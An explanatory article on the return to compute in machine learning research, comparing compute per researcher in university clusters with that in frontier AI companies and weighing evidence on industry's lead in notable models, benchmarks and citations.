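# Research productivity of compute-rich and compute-poor machine learning groups

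## Compute, research output and how the return to compute is measured

In machine learning, compute is the computing power that researchers use to build and study models. It is one of the main inputs to the field, along with people and data. Some groups, mostly inside large technology companies, have thousands of times more compute per researcher than others. A group counts as compute-rich or compute-poor relative to the rest of the field at the same time, since a cluster that was large in 2018 is small now. The main question about such groups is how large the return to compute is, meaning the extra research output that extra compute produces when people, data and topic stay the same.

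Companies have overtaken universities in building the largest models. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, link this lead to compute that universities cannot afford. Other researchers give more credit to the talented people and large datasets that companies have also gathered. Still others hold that researchers can do important work with limited compute, and that scarcity can improve their work because those who cannot run the biggest experiment have to look for a better method.

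### Units of compute

Researchers train and run most machine learning models on GPUs (graphics processing units), which suit the work because they do many simple calculations at once. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication. The V100, a GPU widely used around 2020, has a peak speed of 125 trillion of these operations per second. A GPU-hour is one GPU occupied for one hour, regardless of how many operations it performs. When people say that one model took ten times the compute of another, they usually mean total training operations, the number of operations used to train each model.

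The research group Epoch AI keeps a large database of machine learning models, and its *Estimation* gives the arithmetic that connects these units. Total operations equal the number of chips times the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and their utilization, which is the fraction of peak speed they reached. The image model ImageGPT took about 2,500 V100-days to train, which comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ operations at an assumed utilization of 30 percent. When a developer publishes a language model's design, readers can estimate the total more directly by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of training examples, the number of passes over the data, and 6. Each parameter takes six operations per example, two when the model processes the example and four when the training algorithm works out how to adjust the parameter.

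Utilization is the main reason peak capacity differs from compute used. *MFU*, a technical page from Harvard's Kempner Institute, defines it as the throughput a training run achieves divided by the hardware's peak. Epoch AI finds that utilization in large runs is typically 30 to 50 percent, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. At 40 percent, a thousand GPUs do as much work as 400 running at their peak. The gap can be wider if a cluster also sits idle or spends time serving customers.

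Even an exact compute total would leave things out. The final training run, which produces the released version of a model, is only part of a lab's research compute, which includes everything used to develop models, such as experiments. Operations also differ in value. Language models first go through pre-training on large, general datasets, which is usually the stage that uses the most compute. Some then go through reasoning training, in which they practise working through problems step by step. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training for OpenAI's o1-high probably took less than 10 percent of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, yet the return per operation seems to have been far higher for reasoning training.

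For many company models, the total training compute is a guess. Epoch AI's ranges run from a factor of 3 either way for the best-documented models to a factor of 31 for speculative cases such as GPT-4. AI labs also rarely share data on pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pre-training, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). It includes the loss curve of Anthropic, the AI company that Kaplan co-founded.

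Studies of published papers have even less data to work with. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined 13,921 papers from three conferences on natural language processing, the branch of the field that deals with text. Only 38.5 percent of the papers gave both the GPU model and the number of GPUs. For those, the researchers multiplied the number of GPUs by their peak speed, using the largest set-up in each paper. This measure leaves out running time and utilization, so eight GPUs that ran for an afternoon count the same as eight that ran for three months. It also leaves out compute used through an API, where researchers send queries to a model on a company's machines.

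*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that only 16.5 percent of papers about foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks, stated how many GPUs the work took. For 140 papers, the study compared the published number with the number the first author remembered. The author reported using more GPUs than the paper showed in 46 percent of cases, and fewer in 15 percent. Some of the extra GPUs were used for experiments left out of the final paper. When such errors are random, they tend to pull an estimated return to compute toward zero, because they change a paper's measured compute for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. The choice of unit also matters. The study found that citations were only modestly related to the number of GPUs, but more strongly related to processing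 speed.

### Measures of research output

The simplest measure of output is a count of papers. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,206 papers at leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. A count gives a small variation on a known method the same weight as a new method that is widely adopted.

Citations partly correct for this, since researchers tend to cite work that they build on. But they also depend on a paper's topic, its age, the fame of its authors and citing habits, and a few papers receive most of them. Hao and colleagues found a mean of 40 citations for foundation model papers and a median of 8, so one or two highly cited papers can decide which of two groups looks better. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, classed 12 percent of industry-funded conference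 papers from 2018 to 2022 as highly cited, against 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of papers with none. Industry-funded papers also cited one another disproportionately, but only by about 2 percent, which is too little to explain much of that difference.

Conference awards are based on expert judgement of the work itself. But there are few of them, and committees usually choose winners before anyone knows whether a method will last.

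A benchmark is a standard test on which developers compare models, and a record on one is a clear, dated achievement. But models trained with more compute tend to score higher, so a record may reflect a bigger budget rather than a better idea. Epoch AI also sometimes infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores when the developer discloses little, and it advises researchers to exclude those models from any study of how benchmarks relate to compute.

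Most counts of industry's share of the field use "notable models", a category in Epoch AI's database. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model can qualify through more than 5,000 citations, state-of-the-art performance, over a million monthly users or historical significance. It can also qualify if its training cost exceeds $1 million or 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater, and staff can add other models at their discretion. The cost criterion makes the measure partly circular, because a model can be counted as an output on the basis of the compute used to train it. Epoch AI acknowledges that models with less compute are less likely to meet the criteria or to have public documentation. One of its examples of a model that does not qualify comes from a study that used small board-game models to examine how performance grows with compute. Besiroglu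 and colleagues used an earlier version of the list and dropped the wide-use criterion, on the grounds that companies, unlike universities, already have customers.

Methods, code and trained models that others use may be the most valuable output. They include open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. No full record of this use exists, so studies instead check whether researchers released their code. In a sample of 94 papers that presented new models, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that all-industry teams were about 32 percentage points less likely to release their code than all-academic teams. Coakley and colleagues compared documentation more broadly across some 52,000 papers and found no systematic difference between industry and academia over the decade, with industry ahead from 2018 on. The results are compatible because Coakley and colleagues classed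 any paper with even one company author as industry.

None of these measures works well for research that companies keep to themselves. Google DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers (Nolan 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). OpenAI and the French company Mistral publish mostly through their own channels, which conference data do not cover. The share of conference papers with an industry author has fallen since its peak between 2018 and 2021, and Coakley and colleagues suggest that firms may be holding back the work closest to their products. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an unusually direct view inside one company, because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had access to internal evidence. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that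 METR had found most informative, describing it as confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes some remedies, including public figures on how a lab divides its compute.

Compute-rich groups are the most likely to keep their research secret, so counts of papers and citations understate their output. Counts of notable models tend to overstate it.

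### From a gap between groups to a return

Consider two hypothetical groups with the same number of researchers. Group A has 1,000 GPUs and its papers collect 3,000 citations a year, while group B has 10 GPUs and its papers collect 1,000. A has 100 times the compute and 3 times the citations, and it averages 3 citations per GPU each year, compared with 100 for B. A funder with GPUs to give away would want to know the marginal return, which is how many citations one more GPU would add to each group, but these figures don't show it.

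To get from the gap to a return, economists use an elasticity, the percentage change in output that goes with a one percent change in an input. For two groups the formula is:

elasticity = ln(output of A ÷ output of B) ÷ ln(compute of A ÷ compute of B)

The natural logarithm, ln, turns ratios into differences, so the formula compares proportional changes. Here it gives ln 3 ÷ ln 100 = 1.10 ÷ 4.61 ≈ 0.24. One percent more compute goes with about 0.24 percent more citations, and ten times the compute with 10^0.24, or about 1.7, times as many.

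That estimate is naive because it attributes the entire gap to compute. Suppose half of the logarithmic gap is due to A's better researchers. Their ability then multiplies A's citations by about 1.73, and compute multiplies them by another 1.73, for a combined factor of 3. The numerator falls from 1.10 to 0.55, and the elasticity falls to about 0.12. Ten times the compute now brings 32 percent more citations instead of 73 percent. Real estimates can be even lower. Chen and colleagues found that ten times the GPU capability was associated with 18.8 percent more citations per paper (counting each paper's citations plus one), an elasticity of roughly 0.07.

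If the elasticity is the same at every scale, the marginal return is the elasticity times the average output per GPU. At an elasticity of 0.12, one more GPU would add about 0.36 citations a year at A, the compute-rich group, and about 12 at B, the compute-poor one. That is about thirty times as many at B, even though A produces more in total. Output does not always rise this smoothly, however. A model that needs eight GPUs to fit in memory will not run on seven, so a group may gain nothing from its seventh GPU and a great deal from its eighth.

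### Selection, reverse causality and bundling

Selection means that better researchers or better projects end up where the compute is. Harvard's Kempner Institute has a cluster of roughly 1,100 GPUs and gives its affiliates priority on it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026). If the institute picks affiliates partly for their promise, they would probably have published more than their colleagues even with equal hardware. Company pay has the same effect on a larger scale. Nolan compares the salaries on offer to those of professional athletes and lists people who have moved between labs, including John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold and left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026. A simple comparison of labs would attribute any discoveries Jumper makes at Anthropic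 to the company's compute.

Reverse causality arises when a group's success brings it more compute. Epoch AI attributes the fast growth of compute at OpenAI and Anthropic to their rapid growth in revenue and funding, much of which followed from models they had already built. Output and compute measured in the same year would therefore rise together even if the new chips had not yet produced anything. Failure can also bring in compute. Fortune (2026) quoted a person who said that Google tends to respond to serious underperformance with a reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute". In such cases, a simple comparison of compute and output makes compute look less useful than it is.

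Another difficulty is that compute usually comes with other resources. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that large clusters need dedicated engineers to run them and deal with hardware failures, whereas doctoral students in machine learning often work alone or in small teams. Several leading industry research groups belong to cloud providers, which already have the data centres and staff. Gnewuch and Ruas describe the big technology companies as combining data, computing power and skilled people. Research topics also differ, since academic work is more varied and much of it needs little compute.

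Bundling is harder to correct for than selection, because the bundled resources may be productive only together. If a thousand GPUs and a team of engineers are each useless without the other, there is no correct way to divide the credit between them. The return to compute then depends on what a group already has, so a university department and a company lab could get very different results from the same additional GPUs.

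Researchers can adjust for a group's topic, size and past record, but not for differences they can't observe. A stronger design is the quasi-experiment, which uses a rule or accident that gave some researchers more compute for reasons unrelated to their merit. For instance, if a programme scores proposals and funds everything above 80 points, applicants with 81 and 79 are probably similar, so a later difference in their output is more likely to come from the award. If the award also includes money for staff, the comparison measures the return to the whole award, not just the compute.

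## How much compute researchers in universities and companies have

A typical university researcher can use a few GPUs for a few days at a time. Five leading AI developers each had the equivalent of 600,000 to 1.7 million GPUs at the end of 2025, and most have added many more since. The evidence on universities comes mainly from one small survey and announcements of new clusters. Most company totals are outside estimates based on electrical power, chip purchases or spending.

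### What university researchers can use

The most detailed data on ordinary academic hardware come from April 2024, when Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues asked AI researchers what hardware they could use for a single project (*$100K or 100 Days*, 2024). Fifty people at 35 institutions answered, about 60 percent of them PhD students. The team shared the survey by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels, so the sample was not random, and people unhappy with their hardware may have been more likely to reply.

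The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. The published papers in Hao and colleagues' data also used a median of four GPUs.

Four GPUs can provide very different amounts of compute, depending on the model. Nvidia's RTX 3090, a desktop card common among the respondents, cost $1,300 and had 24 gigabytes of memory. The company's A100, a data-centre chip, cost $19,000, had 80 gigabytes and ran more than four times as fast. Only 10 percent of respondents had access to the H100, then Nvidia's newest generation.

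Renting did little to make up for the shortage, since 85 percent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of buying a machine with eight A100s at under $200,000, and the price of reserving the same hardware from Amazon for five years at about $650,000. Most respondents used their GPUs to run existing models, fine-tune them (train them further on a specific task) or train small ones. Only 17 percent did any pre-training, and their models had fewer than a billion parameters.

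Khandelwal and colleagues then tested how much pre-training such hardware allows. One test case was Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, which its developers had trained on 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. Khandelwal's team timed a few training steps on each set-up and extrapolated to a full run. With default settings, four A100s would have taken 41 days. The team then searched combinations of known techniques for saving time and memory, such as dividing the model among the GPUs so that each stores only a part. The best combination cut the estimate to 18 days, or 72 GPU-days.

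Researchers can also shorten training by buying more expensive hardware. The same run would take about eight days on a $130,000 machine with four H100s, and 108 days on a $4,000 machine with two RTX 3090s. But researchers soon run out of options as models grow. Pythia-6.9B, which is about seven times larger, could not be trained on a single A100 with any of the techniques, and training it on eight would take 77 days. Even the better-equipped respondents usually had eight GPUs for only days.

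### Queues and time limits

Those training times exclude any wait for GPUs. On a shared cluster, researchers submit jobs to a queue, and a job starts only when enough GPUs are idle. One respondent told Khandelwal and colleagues that the wait could reach two to three days, and another said waits were "a lot longer during deadlines", when many groups are finishing papers for the same conference.

Clusters often limit the length of a job as well, so that nobody holds the hardware for too long. Suppose the limit is a week and each wait in the queue lasts three days. The 18-day Pythia run then becomes three jobs, and the researcher has to save the model at the end of each and reload it at the start of the next. Including the waits, the run takes 27 days. If it fails because of a bad setting, a second attempt takes another 27 days.

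A cluster's total size can also overstate how much compute a researcher can use for one model. In the survey, 41 percent of respondents said their cluster did not support jobs that run across several machines. One machine usually holds no more than eight GPUs, so these researchers were limited to about that many per model, even if their university owned hundreds.

Elise Porter, executive director of Harvard's Kempner Institute, said that at most institutions one large project would halt everyone else's research for months (John, 2026, *Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard*). The institute bought enough hardware that one project can now reserve nearly 400 GPUs while smaller jobs continue on the rest.

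### University clusters in 2025 and 2026

The Kempner cluster is one of the largest that a university keeps for its own researchers. Its 1,144 GPUs include 384 H100s and 424 H200s, which are a version of the H100 with more memory. The cluster had 528 GPUs before its 2026 expansion.

New York University's Torch cluster has more than 500 H200s and serves fields ranging from climate modelling to Alzheimer's research, according to insideHPC's *NYU Unveils ‘Torch’ NVIDIA Supercomputer* (2025). Princeton bought 300 H100s for larger projects in its language and intelligence initiative, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Research Photo*. The Princeton computer scientist Danqi Chen said in a lecture reported by Columbia Engineering that the university's GPUs were "in no way comparable to the industry scale", but allowed meaningful work on training models. Stanford HAI's *Marlowe* reports that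 Stanford's first large GPU cluster has 248 H100s for all seven schools.

The University of Texas at Austin says in *UT Eclipses 5,000 GPUs To Increase Dominance in Open-Source AI* that it has more than 5,000 GPUs, but its staff and students cannot use all of them freely. Most belong to Horizon, a supercomputer that the US National Science Foundation is funding for researchers well beyond Texas. The university has set aside more than 1,000 GPUs for its Center for Generative AI, where faculty and students can run jobs that need hundreds at once. The Center's total is a better comparison with Harvard's figure because Horizon is shared with researchers elsewhere.

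These universities are far from typical. A professor at an American liberal arts college told Khandelwal and colleagues that the college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four RTX 3090s. A respondent in Oman said that GPUs were hard to find anywhere in the Middle East. Swiss universities, by contrast, were about to share 10,000 H100s under a national initiative. In the training tests by Khandelwal and colleagues, four RTX 3090s would take 77 days to train Pythia-1B, compared with 72 days for one A100 and 34 for one H100, although the four cards did better relative to the A100 and H100 on most of the other models. A well-funded university can therefore have hundreds of times as much total compute as a small college, or more.

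Companies' computing power has grown faster than that of even the richest universities. In *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024) noted that Princeton announced its 300 H100s in the same week that Meta announced 350,000, and they estimated companies' advantage at more than 1,000-fold. The Kempner Institute has since roughly doubled its GPU count. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

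### What the largest companies have

Companies use many kinds of chips, so Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a fast, low-precision format, by the H100's. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, and a GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5.

The table's estimates for the end of 2025 come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and those for 2024 come from the accompanying *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Both sets of estimates cover research, training and inference (running finished models, mostly for customers). SpaceXAI is the developer formerly called xAI.

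| Developer | End of 2024, H100-equivalents | End of 2025, H100-equivalents | 90% range for 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

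The OpenAI figure has the best evidence because the company has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it uses. This capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so 1.9 gigawatts could run about 1.3 million of them. A GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but has the computing power of 2.5 H100s. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI added chips in the same proportions in which Nvidia sold them, and estimates a total of 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A separate estimate, based on OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, is 1.64 million. The two estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 384,000 and 506,000.

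The estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on an OpenAI investor memo, obtained by taekim and described in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI used the memo to argue that its own lead in compute was large and growing, so it had little reason to exaggerate Anthropic's capacity. Anthropic's reported cloud spending was about 42 percent of OpenAI's that year, which suggests a smaller total, although Anthropic uses cheaper chips. Epoch AI estimates that a single Amazon campus in Indiana supplied Anthropic with 470,000 H100-equivalents, so a total near a million H100-equivalents is plausible.

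Google and Meta own their chips, but their AI labs have to share them with the rest of the company. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which Epoch AI assumes 69 percent were installed and running. About half of Google's capacity goes to its cloud business, which rents out chips and runs Gemini models for business customers. Advertising, search and other products use part of the rest. Epoch AI's best guess is that 46 percent of the running capacity went to DeepMind's research and models, which gives the 1.58 million in the table, but it says this share involves "significant guesswork" and could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents and used many of them to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

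Confusing the compute a company owns with the compute it uses can therefore lead to errors of a factor of three for Google, and much larger ones for OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of the hardware they use. The five developers together used about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a little under 40 percent of the 16 million that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates were running worldwide.

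All these totals are out of date. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026) lists deals as of October 2026 that add up to roughly 29 gigawatts for OpenAI and 13 for Anthropic. But most of those figures are upper limits on future supply and a poor guide to how many chips researchers can use today.

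### Chips per researcher

Dividing these totals by the number of researchers gives a rough measure of the gap. This is easiest for Stanford, because the number of people with access to its cluster, Marlowe, is public. More than 500 researchers can use Marlowe's 248 H100s (NVIDIA, 2026), or about half a GPU each. Many of them work in fields such as medicine or materials science and may use the cluster only occasionally. If half are active at a given time, each active researcher has about one GPU, and if only 100 are, each has about 2.5.

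The estimate of OpenAI's research compute first excludes the chips that serve customers. Epoch AI reports that the company split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D) in 2025. The calculation below therefore uses a range of 40 to 60 percent for R&D, with 50 percent as the middle case.

The number of researchers is the least certain input. OpenAI had 770 total employees in late 2023, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* puts the total staff of Anthropic, a company of similar standing, at roughly 5,000 in June 2026. Neither figure is a count of OpenAI's researchers at the end of 2025, so the calculation assumes 2,000, with limits of 1,000 and 5,000. The upper limit would require almost everyone at a company of Anthropic's size to work on research.

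| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI's H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 1,251,000 | 1,743,000 | 2,185,000 |
| Share used for research and training | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Research staff (assumed) | 5,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| **H100-equivalents per OpenAI researcher** | **100** | **436** | **1,311** |
| H100s in Stanford's Marlowe | 248 | 248 | 248 |
| Active users (assumed) | 500 | 250 | 100 |
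| **H100s per Stanford researcher** | **0.5** | **1.0** | **2.5** |

In the middle case, an OpenAI researcher has about 440 times as much compute as a Stanford researcher. The ratio falls to 40 with the low figure for OpenAI and the high one for Stanford, and rises to about 2,600 with the reverse. Each extreme requires every assumption to be wrong in the same direction, so a ratio in the hundreds is more likely. If five people at the liberal arts college share the desktop computer, each has less than a tenth of an H100, based on the Pythia-1B timings, and an OpenAI researcher has about 5,000 times as much.

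Averages like these differ from what any one person can use. Stanford HAI reported that a Stanford team led by Dan Yamins ran a 24-hour trial for an 80-billion-parameter model on 192 of Marlowe's H100s. The trial used 4,608 GPU-hours, more than the 4,300 or so that each of 500 users would get in a year if time were divided equally. A researcher at a company doesn't control 436 GPUs either, because managers decide which projects get large allocations and part of the total goes to final training runs.

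The gap in compute per person has probably widened. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, or about 134 for each of its 770 employees, counting all staff and all uses. Its compute grew 17-fold by the end of 2025, so it would have needed about 13,000 employees by then to keep that average from rising.

Companies now compete for staff by offering more compute per researcher. In 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised that its Superintelligence Labs would have "by far the greatest compute per researcher". Epoch AI could not estimate the lab's total compute from this promise because Meta did not say whom it counts as a researcher or whether it includes compute used for large training runs and for serving customers.

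### Compute that researchers buy by the query

A university group can also use a company's chips without renting them, by querying a model through an API and paying according to how much text the model reads and writes. Epoch AI's totals include much of this hardware as part of a developer's inference compute, but a university's list of its own equipment leaves it out.

As a rough estimate, $10,000 spent on model queries could pay for about 1,300 to 4,000 H100-hours, or one H100 running continuously for about 8 to 24 weeks. This assumes gross margins of 40 to 80 percent, the range Epoch AI considers for Anthropic, which would leave $2,000 to $6,000 for the cost of running the model. It also assumes that nearly all of that money goes to chips, at about $1.50 per H100-hour, a typical price on long contracts in 2025. For a student with a half-share of a GPU at Stanford, the upper estimate could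 nearly double a year's compute.

Paying for access to a developer's model lets a group use a model it could never have trained. The developer uses the training compute once, and every later user benefits without having to count that compute as their own. The same is true of open-weight models. Meta used 16,000 H100s to train Llama 3 405B, more than 50 times as many as Princeton bought, and any university with enough memory to run the model can study it.

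Paid access to a company's model can replace a researcher's own hardware for only some kinds of research. Researchers can use it to test how the model behaves, generate training data or build a system around the model. But they need control of the training run to experiment on pre-training, and they need the model's parameters to study its internal calculations. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not provide the parameters of their main models. The developer can also withdraw a version of the model before anyone has repeated an experiment on it.

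These hidden forms of compute make it harder to compare compute-rich and compute-poor groups. A group whose paper lists two GPUs may also have spent tens of thousands of dollars on queries, or may have started from a model that took thousands of GPUs to train. Counting only the two GPUs makes the group look more productive for its compute than it was.

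## The view that compute explains industry's lead

Academic teams built larger AI models than companies did until about 2010, when companies pulled ahead. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) counts 25 prominent state-of-the-art models from industry teams in 2022 and only 2 from academic teams. People who credit compute for this lead argue that the best methods of the period needed more hardware than universities could afford, so the best results came from the groups that had that hardware.

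### The argument from inputs to outputs

In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson argued that industry had come to dominate the inputs to AI research (computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers) and that this dominance was "translating into AI research outcomes".

"The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research" traced much of industry's advantage to spending. Companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI in 2021, while US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent the same amount as those agencies on DeepMind alone in 2019. Academics' demand for GPUs on Canada's national computing platform had grown 25-fold since 2013, and in recent years the platform could meet only about 20 percent of it. In image classification, industry's models had on average 29 times as many parameters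 as academic ones by 2021.

Ahmed and his co-authors then looked at three kinds of output.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---:|---:|
| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Ten largest AI models that came from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Time that industry, alone or with universities, held the record on 20 benchmarks | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

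The 96 percent figure for the largest models is weak evidence about the return to compute, though it is the most dramatic. The three researchers used parameter count as a proxy for both a model's capabilities and the compute used to train it. The figure therefore mostly shows who could afford to train very large models, and indicates little about what they gained by doing so.

Benchmark records are better evidence, because a model has to perform well to set one. In sentiment analysis, where a model judges whether a text is positive or negative, academia held the record 77 percent of the time until 2017. From 2020 on, industry always held it, alone or with university partners. Across all 20 benchmarks combined, the change was smaller because industry was already involved in most records before 2017.

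Researchers studying scaling had found that a deep learning model's performance depends heavily on the compute used to train it, so whoever can afford the largest training run should usually hold the record. Ahmed and his co-authors added that some useful capabilities seem to appear only in very large models. Academics who cannot train or access such a model cannot study those capabilities.

They also rejected the idea that universities could leave applied work to companies and concentrate on basic research. In AI, the same models are often used for both. In 2017, Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind most current language models. It was an advance in basic research, and companies began using it in products almost immediately. A lead in applied work can therefore become a lead in basic research too.

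This evidence does not separate the effect of compute from the effects of the other two inputs. The share of new North American AI PhDs who went to industry rose from 21 percent to almost 70 percent over the same period, so the output figures would look much the same if people had mattered more than hardware.

### Compute-intensive topics

Besiroglu and colleagues measured the compute divide between academia and industry in three ways. They first identified which of about 650 notable models were in the top quarter for training compute in their time. Academic labs built around 65 percent of these compute-intensive models in the early 2010s and around 10 percent in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams with only industry researchers built 81 percent of them. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year, industry labs built 16 on their own and academic institutions built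 one.

They also compared the hardware that researchers reported in 2021 papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Teams with industry authors used hardware about five times as powerful as other teams. About 30 percent of the teams with industry authors had better equipment than the best-equipped academic team, while many of the rest had hardware similar to that of academic teams. Because university groups with even one company co-author were counted as industry, the comparison probably understates the gap between purely academic and purely industrial teams.

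The third measure covers far more research, about 1.2 million publications in the 25 largest subfields of machine learning. Besiroglu and colleagues counted words in the abstracts that suggest heavy use of compute, such as "GPU", "parallelism" and "billion", and compared the growth in these words between 2012 and 2021 with the change in the share of papers by academic-only teams. When compute-related words rose by 10 percent in a subfield, the academic-only share fell by 1.73 percent. The association was stronger in natural language processing (2.43 percent) and language modelling (2.76 percent).

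This result fits the compute view, but it could also come from a change in who publishes. Suppose company researchers always mention compute twice as often as academics do. If more of them move into machine translation because their employers want to sell it, the average number of mentions rises and the academic share falls, even though nobody's work has become more compute-intensive. The choice of words adds to the problem, because Besiroglu and colleagues drew them from the abstracts of papers on large models and included "GPT", "Megatron" and "GShard", which are names of company models or systems. They report that the general pattern holds under other reasonable choices of terms. Mentions of compute also grew by 17.8 percent in academic abstracts, against 33 percent in industry ones, so the arrival of company researchers can't account for all of the growth.

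Many academics kept working on these topics by using models that companies had built and released. The clearest case is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Training even the standard versions of BERT could cost too much for an academic project, but anyone could download the trained model. Besiroglu and colleagues searched NeurIPS papers for BERT and two of its variants, and counted those that studied or adapted the model. They found 20 in 2019 and 65 in 2021, a rise from 1.4 to 2.8 percent of the conference's papers. They excluded papers that used BERT only as a point of comparison, so its full influence was wider.

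The spread of BERT gives some support to the compute view, because academics were relying on a model they could rarely have made themselves. It also gave Google some influence over what they studied. Besiroglu and colleagues warn that a released model can become a standard and discourage competing designs. But a good university paper about BERT also used Google's compute, which a count of the group's own GPUs would not include.

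Companies' direct role in this sharing has since shrunk. Google and Meta were once the main sources of downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, but by 2025 they accounted for a fairly small share, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Community groups' share grew. One of these groups works on BERT, a Google model, so part of the shift is from a company's own copy of a model to other people's versions of it.

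### Notable models since 2023

The AI Index, Stanford HAI's yearly statistical report, counts notable models by sector using Epoch AI's database. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) gives the often-repeated count for 2023 of 51 models from industry and 15 from academia. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) and the 2026 edition give the counts for 2024 and 2025.

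| Year of release | Industry | Academia | Industry and academia together | Other |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 51 | 15 | 21 | – |
| 2024 | 55 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 2025 | 87 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

Industry's share of notable models rose from about 60 percent to 90 percent and then to 92 percent. In 2025, OpenAI released 19 notable models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. From 2014 to 2025, Google produced 191, compared with 26 each for Stanford and Tsinghua, the two most productive universities.

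The zero for 2024 understates academia's role. MIT and the University of California, Berkeley each contributed to two notable models that year, and Tsinghua contributed to four in 2025. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* classifies a model as a collaboration only if companies and universities each supply at least 30 percent of the authors, so a model by eight company researchers and two professors counts as industry.

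Stanford HAI also warns that Epoch AI may not have identified any academic models from 2024 yet, since academic papers can take years to gain recognition. Early counts are incomplete. The 2025 edition listed 61 notable models for 2024, and a year later the total had reached 98. But each row of the table comes from a count made within a few months of the end of that year, so the delay affected all three years and can't easily explain why academia's count fell from 15 to almost nothing. Either universities produced fewer notable models, or Epoch AI's criteria became harder for them to meet.

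These counts are also a poor measure of how much extra compute adds to output. In the 2026 edition, the total number of notable models falls from 119 in 2023 to 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025, although the power capacity of the data centres that OpenAI uses grew more than ninefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Companies used much of their new hardware to train larger models and serve more customers, and a count of models does not measure most of what they gained.

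### Highly cited papers

Academia does much better in citations. Stanford HAI identified the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year and sorted them by the authors' employers. Academic teams wrote 34 of the top papers from 2021, 27 from 2022 and 42 from 2023, while industry teams wrote 17, 19 and 7. Joint industry-academic teams wrote another 31, 35 and 25. Industry teams alone wrote only 6 of the top papers from 2024.

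Academia leads partly because it publishes so much. It produced about 85 percent of all AI publications in 2023 but only 42 of the top 100, about half the number proportional to its output. Industry produced about 7 percent of publications and 7 of the top 100. Papers by mixed teams, many with a company author, make up most of the difference.

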